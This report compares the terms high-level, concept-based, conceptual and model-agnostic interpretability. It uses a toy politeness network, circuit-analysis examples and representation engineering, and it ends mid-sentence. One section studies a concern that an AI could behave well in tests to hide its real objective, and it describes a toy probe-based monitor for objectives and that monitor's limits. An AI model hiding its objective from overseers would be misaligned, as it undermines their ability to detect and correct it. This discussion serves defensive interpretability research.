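# High-level, concept-based, conceptual and model-agnostic interpretability: what the terms mean and whether they differ

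## What interpretability explains, and where the four names come from

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why an AI system behaves as it does. Most current systems are neural networks, which are large collections of simple arithmetic units ("neurons") joined by adjustable numbers ("weights"). A training process tunes the weights until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers have to design only this training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

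Researchers disagree about what a good explanation of an AI system would look like. Some want to trace its computation from component to component, which is mechanistic interpretability, at least in the narrow sense of the term. Others want broader statements about the goals the system pursues, the concepts it represents, or how its outputs change with its inputs. This broader work has no agreed name. Researchers use the terms "high-level", "concept-based", "conceptual" and "model-agnostic" interpretability, and it is not obvious whether these describe four kinds of research or fewer.

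The four names came up together on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish informal work, in the comments on Daniel Tan's *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (30 December 2024). The post proposed another name for this broader kind of research. One commenter listed terms that researchers already used for "this and related areas": high-level interpretability, concept-based interpretability (with "conceptual" in brackets as a variant) and model-agnostic interpretability. The comment also listed "LLM psychology" and "model psychology", both for the behavioural study of large language models (LLMs), and proposals such as "LLM behavioural science", "science of evals" and "cognitive interpretability". A reply added "empirical interpretability", in the hope that it would carry few unwanted associations. The first comment is good evidence that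 people used the four names for neighbouring work, but it defines none of them, so it is rather weak evidence that they mean the same thing.

Its writer was unsure whether to name the area at all. A name helps newcomers notice the area. But the area might be too mixed to form a single subfield, and a name might make work near the label easier to see and other work harder to see. This second worry would apply even to a coherent field, since what matters is finding the most effective approach, whether or not it fits the label. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) add that private vocabulary cuts a group off from people who could help it. Their example is "polysemanticity" and "superposition", terms that mechanistic researchers use for what the rest of machine learning had long discussed as distributed representations.

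The worry about mixture arose from a particular case. Tan admired work by Owain Evans and collaborators on, for example, the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to answer questions that need "B is A". Another participant objected that "interpretability" is the wrong word for such studies, because researchers make general claims about which outputs follow from which inputs and barely examine the model's internals. Tan conceded the point about internals but kept the word, replying that researchers have long used it for fitting a small, readable model that predicts a larger model's outputs near one input. He seems to be right about the usage, but it means that readers can't tell from the word "interpretability" alone whether anyone has looked inside the network.

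### One small network

A small invented network is enough to introduce the basic vocabulary. It labels short messages as polite or not polite. It receives three numbers: *p* is 1 if the message contains "please", *t* is 1 if it contains "thank you", and *l* is 1 if it has more than twenty words. Otherwise each is 0. Three internal neurons copy these values (h₁ = *p*, h₂ = *t* and h₃ = *l*). A final neuron adds h₁ and h₂, ignores h₃, and outputs "polite" if the sum is at least 1.

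The values of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the network's activations. For "please send the file", they are (1, 0, 0). A feature is a property that the network represents in these numbers. The network represents "contains please" with a single neuron and "polite" with a direction, (1, 1, 0), that spans two neurons. The circuit for politeness consists of h₁, h₂, the final neuron and the weights between them.

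Bereska and Gavves use "feature" more strictly, for a unit of representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. If the two phrases occur independently, "contains please" would count as a feature under this definition, but "polite" would not. Bereska and Gavves also allow for features that match no human concept, so a method that starts from a list of human concepts can miss some features.

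In real networks, a single neuron may respond to pictures of both cats and cars. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in activation space rather than single neurons. Directions are also an approximation. The review cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle.

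To find the politeness direction, a researcher could collect the activations for many messages, label each message by hand, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. In the example, the probe would learn to add h₁ and h₂. A probe for message length would do equally well by reading h₃, even though length has no effect on the output. Bereska and Gavves describe it as a main limitation of probing that it shows which information a network encodes but not whether the network uses it.

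A second difficulty with probes is that a powerful one may succeed through its own learning. Suppose the target is "contains exactly one of the two phrases". No weighted sum of h₁, h₂ and h₃ separates those messages from the rest, so a linear probe fails. A more complex probe succeeds, but only by working out the answer itself from information the network supplies. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes, a preference that makes sense only if networks mostly represent features as directions.

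An intervention gets at use. Changing h₃ from 0 to 1 never alters the output, which settles the matter of length. A common form of intervention, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on a "clean" message that produces the behaviour, say "please send the file, thank you", and store the activations, (1, 1, 0).
2. Run it on a "corrupted" message that lacks the critical part, "send the file", with activations (0, 0, 0).
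3. Run the corrupted message again with h₁ replaced by its stored value, which gives (1, 0, 0).
4. Compare the outputs. The label has changed from "not polite" to "polite", so h₁ is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Patching h₁ in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean run, gives activations (0, 1, 0). The output is still "polite" because h₂ is enough, so h₁ is sufficient but not necessary. If the final neuron required both phrases, restoring h₁ alone would have no effect, but removing it would stop the output from being "polite". A researcher who ran only the second experiment on the original network might wrongly conclude that h₁ plays no part in politeness.

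All of this requires white-box access, which means the researcher can see the activations and weights. With black-box access, a researcher can only send messages and read the labels. They can still discover that adding "please" to a plain request changes its label to polite, that extra words make no difference, and that either phrase is enough.

Black-box access cannot reveal which circuit a network uses. Suppose a second network's first neuron holds the number of polite phrases, *a* = *p* + *t*, its second neuron *b* equals 1 only when both phrases are present, and the output is "polite" when *a* − *b* is at least 1. This network gives every possible message the same label as the first, so no black-box test can tell the two apart, even though their circuits differ. A linear probe for politeness works on both, but it finds the direction (1, 1) across the two relevant neurons of the first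 network and (1, −1) across those of the second.

So the two networks share a behaviour and a represented concept but compute it differently. A researcher who reports that both represent politeness, and that their outputs depend on it, is working above the level of circuits. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion among researchers, defines the mechanistic approach as matching low-level components such as circuits or neurons to the parts of an understandable algorithm, and "then working upward to build an overall understanding". Work above the level of circuits skips that matching, so its explanations don't describe which neurons feed into which.

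A high-level method may still use white-box access, as every probe does, and it may intervene on the model. For example, adding (½, ½, 0) to the activations for "send the file" changes the label to "polite", and doing so requires no knowledge of how the model's components are connected. A method can also start at a high level and end with a circuit. Bereska and Gavves describe one by Davies and colleagues (2023) that starts with the causal properties a set of components should have and then searches for components that fit.

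### An earlier map of the field

The same review divides interpretability into four paradigms, which it arranges from the outside of the model inwards.

| Paradigm | What researchers examine | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Which outputs follow from which inputs | Comparing inputs that differ in one respect; disturbing an input and watching the output |
| Attributional | How much each part of an input contributed to an output | Following gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the input changes |
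| Concept-based | Internal representations of high-level concepts | Probes; reading and altering representations of, say, honesty |
| Mechanistic | Components and the causal steps between them | Circuit analysis; activation patching |

Only one of the four disputed names, "concept-based", is a paradigm on Bereska and Gavves's map. The review uses "model-agnostic" to describe the behavioural paradigm, whose methods work on any model because they don't examine its internals, and once more for phenomena that hold across many models. It mentions "conceptual interpretability" in passing when discussing probes for complex features such as truth, which it also counts as concept-based. It uses "high-level" as an adjective for concepts, representations and mechanisms. The review classes concept-based methods as white-box and model-agnostic methods as black-box, whereas the forum comment had put the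 two terms side by side as names for related work.

The categories are less distinct than the table makes them look. The review separates mechanistic work from concept-based work because mechanistic work seeks causal relationships. But it also says that concept-based researchers manipulate representations to change what a model does, which is a causal experiment. The two still differ in their unit of explanation, which might be a direction for honesty, for example, in concept-based work and is a set of connected components in mechanistic work.

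The attributional paradigm has a similar problem, because it covers methods that need quite different access to a model. The review defines it by gradients, which require access to the weights. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), a study of whether a number in a prompt pulls a language model's numerical answers towards it, adopts the four paradigms and classes its own methods under the first two. For the attributional part, it calculates Banzhaf values, which are roughly the average change in an answer's probability when the number is added to each possible combination of the other parts of the prompt. This calculation needs output probabilities but no gradients.

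Other reviews divide the field differently. Sharkey and colleagues treat concept-based interpretability as one of two approaches *within* mechanistic interpretability. They say reverse engineering starts from a model's components and tries to identify their roles, while concept-based work starts from a role and looks for the components that fill it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists probes and concept-based approaches as separate items, both from outside the mechanistic tradition, whereas Bereska and Gavves treat probes as a leading concept-based method. All three reviews discuss much the same research, so a reader can't infer from the label "concept-based" alone whether a study's authors consider it mechanistic.

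### When a difference in name is a difference in research

None of these works offers a general way to separate disagreements about research from disagreements about vocabulary, so this report uses its own test. It calls a distinction between two names substantive if the distinction changes what access to the model the work needs, what the work explains, what evidence would refute the explanation, or what result researchers obtain, and rhetorical if it changes none of these.

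In the politeness example, a black-box study and a probing study differ in substance, because they need different access to the network and different evidence would refute their claims. A single unexpected label would refute the claim that either phrase makes a message polite. The claim that the network uses a politeness direction could pass every check of that kind and still be refuted if altering the activations along that direction left the label unchanged. If two teams train the same probe on the same activations, their studies don't differ in anything on the list, even if one team calls its work "high-level" and the other calls it "concept-based".

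A new name can pass the test if it brings a new standard. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of how structures combine, to require that an account of a model's parts agree with an account of their meaning. An interpretation that breaks this condition is wrong by the framework's terms, so "compositional interpretability" has a criterion for refutation that the word "mechanistic" alone lacks.

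The fourth item, the result, needs more care than the other three. Two teams can get different results from the same method because one has better data, so different results distinguish two approaches only if the approaches themselves cause the difference. Showing this requires experiments that apply both approaches to the same problem, because definitions cannot establish it.

A rhetorical distinction may still be useful. Tan wanted to keep "interpretability" in the name of his programme partly to signal that its aims were close to those of the mechanistic researchers he was leaving. Colleagues can tell from the name whom he hopes to work with, but it doesn't affect how anyone would check his findings.

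## Mechanistic interpretability, the term the others are set against

Tan described his programme partly by what he was leaving. Similarly, people who use the four disputed names often call work "high-level" or "concept-based" partly to say that it isn't mechanistic. But "mechanistic" has no settled meaning, so this contrast is uninformative. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the mechanistic community does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

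### Four uses of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four things that researchers mean by the word:

- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, which explain all or part of the change from input to output.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
- Narrow cultural: any research that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community.
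- Broad cultural: any research on interpretability, especially the interpretability of language models.

The politeness network illustrates the difference between the two technical uses. A researcher who trains a probe for message length and finds that h₃ encodes it has described the network's internals. This counts under the broad technical use but not the narrow one, because the probe supports no claim about causes. Patching h₁ and watching the label change counts under both. Sending messages and recording the labels counts under neither, although it would still count under the broad cultural use.

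Whether ROME, a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on editing language models, counts as mechanistic depends on how the term is used. It used activation patching, so it is mechanistic under both technical uses. But Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, put ROME outside the field in his 2022 guide. The same guide counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited ROME with the technique, which Saphra and Wiegreffe trace to two papers from 2020. A criterion based on aims might just about justify both verdicts, since ROME's purpose was to edit a model. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, though, the guide avoided a strict technical definition. Nanda wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste.

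Other research counts as mechanistic under all four uses of the term, unless the narrow technical definition is made stricter. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues explained how a language model continues "ABABA" with "B". They found "induction heads", a type of attention head, which is a component that gathers information from other positions in the text. An induction head locates an earlier "A" and, together with other heads, attends to whatever followed it. Some researchers would call an explanation mechanistic only if it covers the complete causal pathway from input to output. The induction-head explanation fails this stricter test because it does not cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern or how it turns the "B" it has attended to into a prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the end-to-end requirement excludes most early mechanistic work and that few researchers have adopted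 it.

### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the cultural uses to a historical accident. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. They trained probes, studied attention, and traced sentiment or syntax to single neurons, sometimes checking the result with causal interventions. They held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop in 2018, and the main NLP conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

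Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in computer vision. The dominant method there was saliency, which highlights the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's output, but by 2020 many researchers doubted it. Olah has confirmed that he wanted a term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency. He first used it publicly in the *Circuits* thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. In that setting the term marked a real difference in method, because circuit analysis traces the weights between neurons instead of highlighting pixels.

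The difference largely disappeared when the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, because NLP researchers were already doing similar things. The two groups barely knew each other. Many of the newcomers had come from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk which deeper understanding could reduce. They published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023, and when they began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, wrote that one paper, on reading and controlling language models at the level of representations, ignored about five years of directly relevant work. Bereska and Gavves would classify that paper as concept-based. Mechanistic researchers also took up gradient-based attribution, which belongs to the family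 of methods that Olah's term was meant to exclude.

NLP researchers then began to adopt the label themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe give social reasons for this: students need advisors, funders need people to fund, and the enthusiasm was for mechanistic interpretability. Both have published in the NLP tradition, and their evidence for the clash is mostly social media posts. The posts show that people felt overlooked, but they are weaker evidence of how much work the second community repeated. The ROME example is easier to check and probably supports their case better.

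The label "mechanistic interpretability" is a poor guide to who is doing the work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) ran into this problem when they surveyed the literature for *Unboxing the Black Box*. A search for the term returned papers on mechanisms in other sciences, and adding "neural networks" excluded relevant papers that don't use that phrase. In the Web of Science database, "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" found 23 publications for 2024, while "interpretable machine learning" found 960. The gap is partly a real difference in size and partly due to the database not listing forum posts.

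### A circuit explained from its components

Many people who do circuit analysis mean something more specific by the term than any of the four uses. In the 2023 discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant defined the field as working upward from components, which they called "bottom-up or reverse engineering approaches", and a second participant was happy with that definition. The definition leaves out some research that examines a model's internals. The discussion mentions two examples: "higher level" interpretability, and methods that use the internals without trying to understand them.

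The standard example of such an explanation is a circuit in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). The task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to". The correct continuation is the indirect object, "Anna", and the model nearly always prefers it to "Tom". A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that carry out something close to this rule:

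1. At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Tom" and register that the name has already occurred. Previous-token heads and induction heads supply the same information by another route.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, Tom) pick up this information and turn the attention of later heads away from "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads, also at the end of the sentence, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

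The last two classes are backup name movers, which do the copying when the main name movers are disabled, and negative name movers, which make the correct answer less likely. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

Wang and colleagues relied mainly on path patching, a finer version of the activation patching that the politeness network illustrated. Path patching replaces only what one head passes to a chosen later component, using activations from a sentence with different names, and leaves the head's other effects unchanged. The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly changed the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom", and found the name movers. Then they looked for heads that changed where the name movers attend, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way towards the input.

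They also tested the circuit as a whole, by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with an average taken over other sentences. The model kept 87% of the original gap between its scores for "Anna" and "Tom". Surprisingly, disabling the name movers reduced the gap by only about 5%, because the backup heads did the copying instead. As with h₁ in the politeness network, this experiment alone would suggest that the name movers hardly matter.

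The explanation is bottom-up in that its parts are individual heads with definite roles, but the researchers started from a behaviour and traced it back. This may be why Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe mechanistic interpretability as building upward from neurons and circuits but also say that a "top-down approach" unites its methods. So "bottom-up" better describes the finished explanation than the order in which researchers work.

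Researchers disagree about how complete such an explanation needs to be. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses replacing an induction head with computer code that does strict induction, and measuring how much of the head's contribution to performance the code restores. The participants estimated 10–20%. The best case they could cite was a "copy suppression" head in GPT-2 small, for which the explanation recovered 77%, or 30–40% in a more specific version. One participant thought that large models would need about 99%. They reasoned that an explanation which recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5, so the unexplained remainder could include everything that makes the larger model dangerous. Another replied that the safety-relevant differences between the two models probably lie in a few crucial places, and that explaining an important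 part of a behaviour may be enough.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by the kind of explanation it produces, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They say this definition clearly separates mechanistic from concept-based interpretability.

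A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself. For a language model, it explains why the network assigns the probabilities it does to possible next words. It doesn't cover the software around the network, such as the method for choosing a word from those probabilities or the tools the system can use. This definition excludes most tests of a system's capabilities, as well as reading a system's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the field focuses on models by historical accident and that someone could study whole systems in a causal-mechanistic way.

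An ontic explanation refers to real entities. Their example of an explanation that fails this condition is that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. It gives a sequence of causes, but the aether doesn't exist. The condition is harder to apply to neural networks, and they admit that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real. They respond by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's predictive success would be a miracle if the theory weren't roughly true. If an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, and its representations behave as expected under intervention, we have reason to think that it describes something real.

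A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. An example is "The atoms vibrated more, which increased their average spacing, which lengthened the rod." Saying that the rod expanded because all metals expand when heated doesn't qualify, because it appeals to a general law. The requirement also excludes statistical correlations and explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood.

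The paper doesn't explain the falsifiability condition, but its companion, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), says that explanations should yield testable predictions. It treats this as essential to any scientific explanation, so the condition doesn't distinguish mechanistic explanations from other scientific ones. Meeting all four conditions also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. The companion paper describes two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model.

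### Testing the boundary on a concept that has effects

In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi label concept-based interpretability "non-Causal-Mechanistic", the only reason they give for not counting it as mechanistic interpretability. This seems right for a probe, which only finds a correlation, but less obviously right for a method that finds a direction for a concept (such as a concept activation vector) and then changes activations along it to see the effect.

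The politeness direction (1, 1, 0) is a simple case. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations *h(x)* represent a property *Z*, and the direction meets all of them:

- Information: the activations carry enough information about *Z* to train a successful probe. Here the probe adds h₁ and h₂.
- Use: removing this information makes the model worse at its task. Removing the part of the activations that lies along (1, 1, 0) turns (1, 0, 0) into (½, −½, 0), so h₁ + h₂ falls to 0. The same happens for every message, and the network labels all of them "not polite".
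- Misrepresentation: an intervention can make the model mistake an input without *Z* for one with it. Adding (½, ½, 0) to the activations for "send the file" had this effect.

The explanation "this network represents politeness along (1, 1, 0) and bases its label on that" is therefore causal. It is also model-level, it refers to actual activations, and a single polite label after the direction is removed would refute it. But it doesn't cover the whole causal chain, because it doesn't explain how the word "please" affects the direction or how the final neuron turns the direction into a label.

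These gaps matter because different mechanisms can fill them. In the second politeness network, removing or adding the component along the politeness direction, (1, −1), has exactly the same effects on the labels as in the first. The concept-based account is true of both networks, each with its own direction, but doesn't show that the second checks whether the two phrases occur together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be "explanatorily faithful", meaning that the activations an explanation implies at each layer closely match the model's. An account of the first network's circuit would fail this test on the second network.

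The definition separates the two fields by requiring completeness rather than causality. However, this requirement also excludes induction heads, and it leaves the indirect-object circuit in doubt, because the 87% figure concerns outputs, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider agreement in outputs insufficient. They accept that some published mechanistic explanations do poorly when checked layer by layer. If they relaxed the requirement to include induction heads, a concept direction with proven effects could reasonably qualify too. Perhaps they could still exclude it because induction heads describe an interaction between components, whereas a direction is a single variable. The boundary would then be between units of explanation, and a concept-based researcher could cross it by adding a few sentences about the neighbouring components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't seem to mind this, as they say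 that concept-based work may provide inputs to mechanistic interpretability.

### Whether the word is only a badge

Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher whom Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, wrote in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They use "mechanism" as philosophers of science do, for a set of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. They call interpretability mechanistic if it aims to explain models by their mechanisms, regardless of which community the researchers belong to. They acknowledge that some people use the term for a particular group, but they deliberately extend it to earlier and parallel work in NLP, computer vision and explainable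 AI with the same aim.

Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, as when a neuron in the brain fires because ion channels open and close. They conclude that no single level of description has a special claim to be mechanistic, and that lower levels aren't more real than higher ones. A high-level explanation could then be fully mechanistic. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simpler causal model is faithful to a detailed one, makes this idea precise. They also call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches misleading, because carefully chosen edge cases and patterns of failure can favour one hypothesis about an algorithm over another. They are right that behaviour can provide such evidence, but no edge case could distinguish the two politeness networks.

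Other recent surveys also define the field by what it studies. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They observe that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although probing is older than the term. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers work that engages with a model's internals, which excludes behavioural evaluation and methods that attribute an output to parts of the input.

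These replies show that the word can have technical content, but not that researchers use it consistently. The proposed definitions also differ. Williams and colleagues require causal mechanisms at any level, *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires only engagement with internals, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a chain without gaps. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how people use the word, while their critics mostly propose how people should use it, so both could be right. By this report's test, each technical definition marks a substantive distinction because it changes what access the work needs or what would refute its explanations, whereas the cultural uses change neither.

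### What each name contrasts with

Whether another term contrasts with "mechanistic" depends on which meaning of "mechanistic" the speaker intends. The table lists Saphra and Wiegreffe's four meanings and two stricter technical ones. In it, "conceptual" is a variant of "concept-based", as in the LessWrong comment, and "model-agnostic" has Bereska and Gavves's black-box sense.

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | High-level | Concept-based or conceptual | Model-agnostic |
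|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: causal mechanisms inside the model | No contrast if it finds internal causes | Contrast for probes alone; overlap once interventions show effects | Contrast |
| Broad technical: any study of internals | No contrast if it examines internals | No contrast | Contrast |
| Narrow cultural: work from one community | Depends on the researchers | Depends on the researchers | Depends on the researchers |
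| Broad cultural: all interpretability | No contrast | No contrast | No contrast |
| Bottom-up: built from low-level components | Contrast | Contrast, unless it continues to the components | Contrast |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi: a causal chain without gaps | Contrast if it explains by purpose or skips steps | Contrast, unless someone fills the gaps | Contrast |

Only "model-agnostic" contrasts with "mechanistic" on every technical reading of "mechanistic", because all of these readings require examining a model's internals and black-box methods don't. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka make the same distinction. They class mechanistic interpretability as "model-specific" and contrast it with LIME and SHAP, two methods that attribute a model's output to features of its input. "Concept-based" and "conceptual" contrast most clearly with "mechanistic" when the work only identifies correlations, and most of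 that contrast disappears once the work includes interventions.

Of these terms, "high-level" depends most on what the speaker means by "mechanistic". It is the opposite of "mechanistic" in the bottom-up sense, but not in the sense Williams and colleagues use. Someone who describes their work as high-level rather than mechanistic is therefore probably assuming the bottom-up definition, and a colleague using a different definition could reasonably say the work is both.

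## High-level interpretability, starting from goals and plans

The narrowest use of "high-level interpretability" began as the opposite of "mechanistic" interpretability in its bottom-up sense. Arun Jose, who posts on LessWrong as "Jozdien", drew the contrast in *Trying to isolate objectives*. In his terms, low-level interpretability examines small components of a model to build up to larger ones. High-level interpretability looks directly for a large-scale structure or property, such as the objective a model pursues, whether it carries out an optimisation, or whether it is myopic (concerned only with immediate results). These properties have "a singular answer for the entire model". Jose expected both approaches to lead to the same understanding, and thought starting from the top was feasible for at least some targets.

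His own target was the objective of a small network that had learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards some outcomes and adjusts the weights to make them more frequent. He tried the following:

1. Train a network on one reward, A, until it knows its environment well.
2. Train it further on an unrelated reward, B, in the same environment.
3. Compare the weights before and after step 2. Since the network already knew the environment, the change should consist mostly of a new objective.

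This didn't isolate an objective, because the extra training also changed the network's policy, which is how it chooses an action in each situation. Jose then subtracted the change from the earlier network's weights, hoping the result would try to avoid reward B. The subtraction damaged the network's general competence, so he planned to restore some of it with a little more training on A. The retrained network showed no visible tendency to avoid B. He concluded that he had wrongly assumed that reversing a change in the weights reverses the change in the objective.

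He also concluded that he had started experimenting without knowing what an objective would look like. A network might store only a pointer to something in its environment that determines its objective. Or it might have no explicit objective, only habits ("shards") that different situations activate. One commenter thought agents were unlikely to internalise a single objective. Another gave the example of someone planning to get a banana. Monitoring their banana-related neurons might reveal the plan, but rewiring those neurons might not change what the person wants, because the banana is only one step in a larger process.

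### Looking for the cheese

In 2023 Paul Colognese and Jose tried to supply the missing definition. They use "high-level interpretability" for a top-down approach to understanding high-level structures inside AIs, such as objectives, and for building tools to detect them. They were concerned that an AI might behave well in tests to hide its real objective. In that case, its overseers couldn't rely on its behaviour and would have to find the objective inside the network.

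They define an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to select actions that lead to its target outcome. In a thermostat, this is the number that represents the ideal temperature. In a conventional chess engine, it is the function that evaluates positions. From the definition they derive properties that an objective should have:

- It contains information about the target outcome, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish actions that lead there from actions that don't.
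- In a complex environment it includes information about the current situation, such as where the target is now.
- It probably holds this information as abstractions, such as "the location of the cheese", because these are compact.
- The action-selection mechanism uses it.

Colognese and Jose admit that these properties are weak. An agent's general knowledge of its surroundings may have all of them too.

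They tested the idea on networks that move a mouse through a maze, which each network receives as a complete image. One network had learned to reach a piece of cheese, another had learned to reach the top-right corner, and a third was untrained, with random weights. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at most layers to predict where an object was. "Full-image" probes used the activations from all or part of a layer to predict a coordinate. "Convolutional" probes predicted whether the object was at each position in a layer's activation map, using only the activations at that position, so guessing would score 0.5.

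Only the cheese network needs information about the cheese's location, so Colognese and Jose predicted that its probe scores for the cheese would be higher than the other two networks' in the later layers. Its scores were higher in both the middle and later layers. The untrained network also scored above 0.5, probably because this type of network passes a version of the image from layer to layer even without training.

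Next they gave the cheese network mazes that also contained a red gem. They predicted that the middle and later layers would have high scores for the cheese and the mouse, and low scores for the gem, which was irrelevant to the task. This prediction also held. The gem was harder to detect than the cheese in the input layer, but that alone doesn't explain the gap, because the mouse was even harder to detect there and the later layers tracked it well. The gem's scores were about the same as in the untrained network.

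Finally, they turned the experiment into a toy method for detecting objectives. They made 1,500 recordings of the network's activations, each covering one action, and trained probes for the cheese and the gem. The method would shut the network down if the gem scored higher. The cheese, which was the network's actual target, scored higher.

Colognese and Jose had treated a probe's score as a proxy for mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells you about another. A reader pointed out that this is wrong, and they added a correction. If *Z* is the cheese's location, *x* is the image and *h* is the activations that the network computes from *x*, then

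I(*Z*; *h*) ≤ I(*Z*; *x*).

Processing an image can't add information about where the cheese is, so no layer has more mutual information with the cheese's location than the raw image does. A probe measures something closer to usable information, which is the information that this kind of probe can extract. For example, no linear probe could extract from the politeness network whether an input contains exactly one of the two phrases.

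The predictions still hold after the correction because they were about probe scores, but the explanation for them is weaker. A low score for the gem shows only that a linear probe can't easily read its location from the later layers, not that those layers have discarded it. Colognese and Jose had already acknowledged that the network might hold or even use the gem's location in a form that was harder to detect.

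Other limits matter more for detecting objectives. The method needs a list of candidate objectives in advance. It can't distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese", since both require the cheese's location. It also fails for "go to the top-right corner", because all the networks encoded that corner's location. And the researchers couldn't find the action-selection mechanism, so they guessed from the architecture that it would be in the middle or later layers. The experiments therefore never tested whether the mechanism uses the information, which the definition makes essential. An intervention could have tested this. Alex Turner and colleagues had already redirected the same kind of maze network by adding vectors to its activations, but they didn't start from a theory of objectives.

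### The wider use, and representation engineering

Others use "high-level" more loosely. In the 2023 online discussion, the participant who gave the bottom-up definition contrasted mechanistic work with "high level top down interpretability (both black box and white box)". A commenter on Tan's post used "high-level interpretability" for work that answers top-down questions with top-down methods. The commenter's examples included searching for goals and extracting a model's honest beliefs without human labels. In this wider use, the term doesn't specify what access to the model the research needs.

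The best-known programme of this kind is representation engineering. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Representation Engineering* as an approach of "top-down transparency" and borrow a contrast from neuroscience. The "Sherringtonian" view, which they compare to mechanistic interpretability, explains thought by connections between individual neurons. The "Hopfieldian" view, which they take as their model, explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They therefore analyse representations of concepts such as honesty or risk, and leave aside how individual neurons produce them.

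Their basic method for finding a representation, linear artificial tomography (LAT), has three steps:

1. Design inputs that bring out the concept. For a concept such as truthfulness, a template asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a statement. For a process such as lying, one prompt tells the model to be honest and a matching prompt tells it to be dishonest.
2. Record the activations. For a concept, the researchers normally use those at the last word or word fragment of the template. For a process, they use those at every point in the model's response.
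3. Find a direction. The researchers usually pair up the inputs, subtract one set of activations from the other, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. They call this the reading vector. To score a new input, they multiply its activations by the reading vector, entry by entry, and add up the results.

Between 5 and 128 inputs are typically enough. The researchers mostly avoid labels when finding the direction, but they use some to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction means "more".

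The politeness network can illustrate the third step. Suppose we have three polite messages, one containing "please", one containing "thank you" and one containing both. Subtracting the activations for a plain message from the activations for each gives the differences (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). If we include both each difference and its negative, so that they average to zero, the first principal component is (1, 1, 0), the politeness direction.

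A vector can steer a network as intended and still be a bad monitor. Suppose the three polite messages are also long and the plain one is short. The differences become (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the first principal component is roughly (1, 1, 1.4). The third entry, message length, now has the largest weight. A long message with neither phrase therefore scores 1.4 on this vector, while a short message with "please" scores only 1. Yet adding half the vector to the activations for "send the file" still changes the label to "polite", because the final neuron gives message length no weight.

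Zou and colleagues steer models in several ways. They can add or subtract a reading vector *v*, or remove the part of the activations *R* that lies along it:

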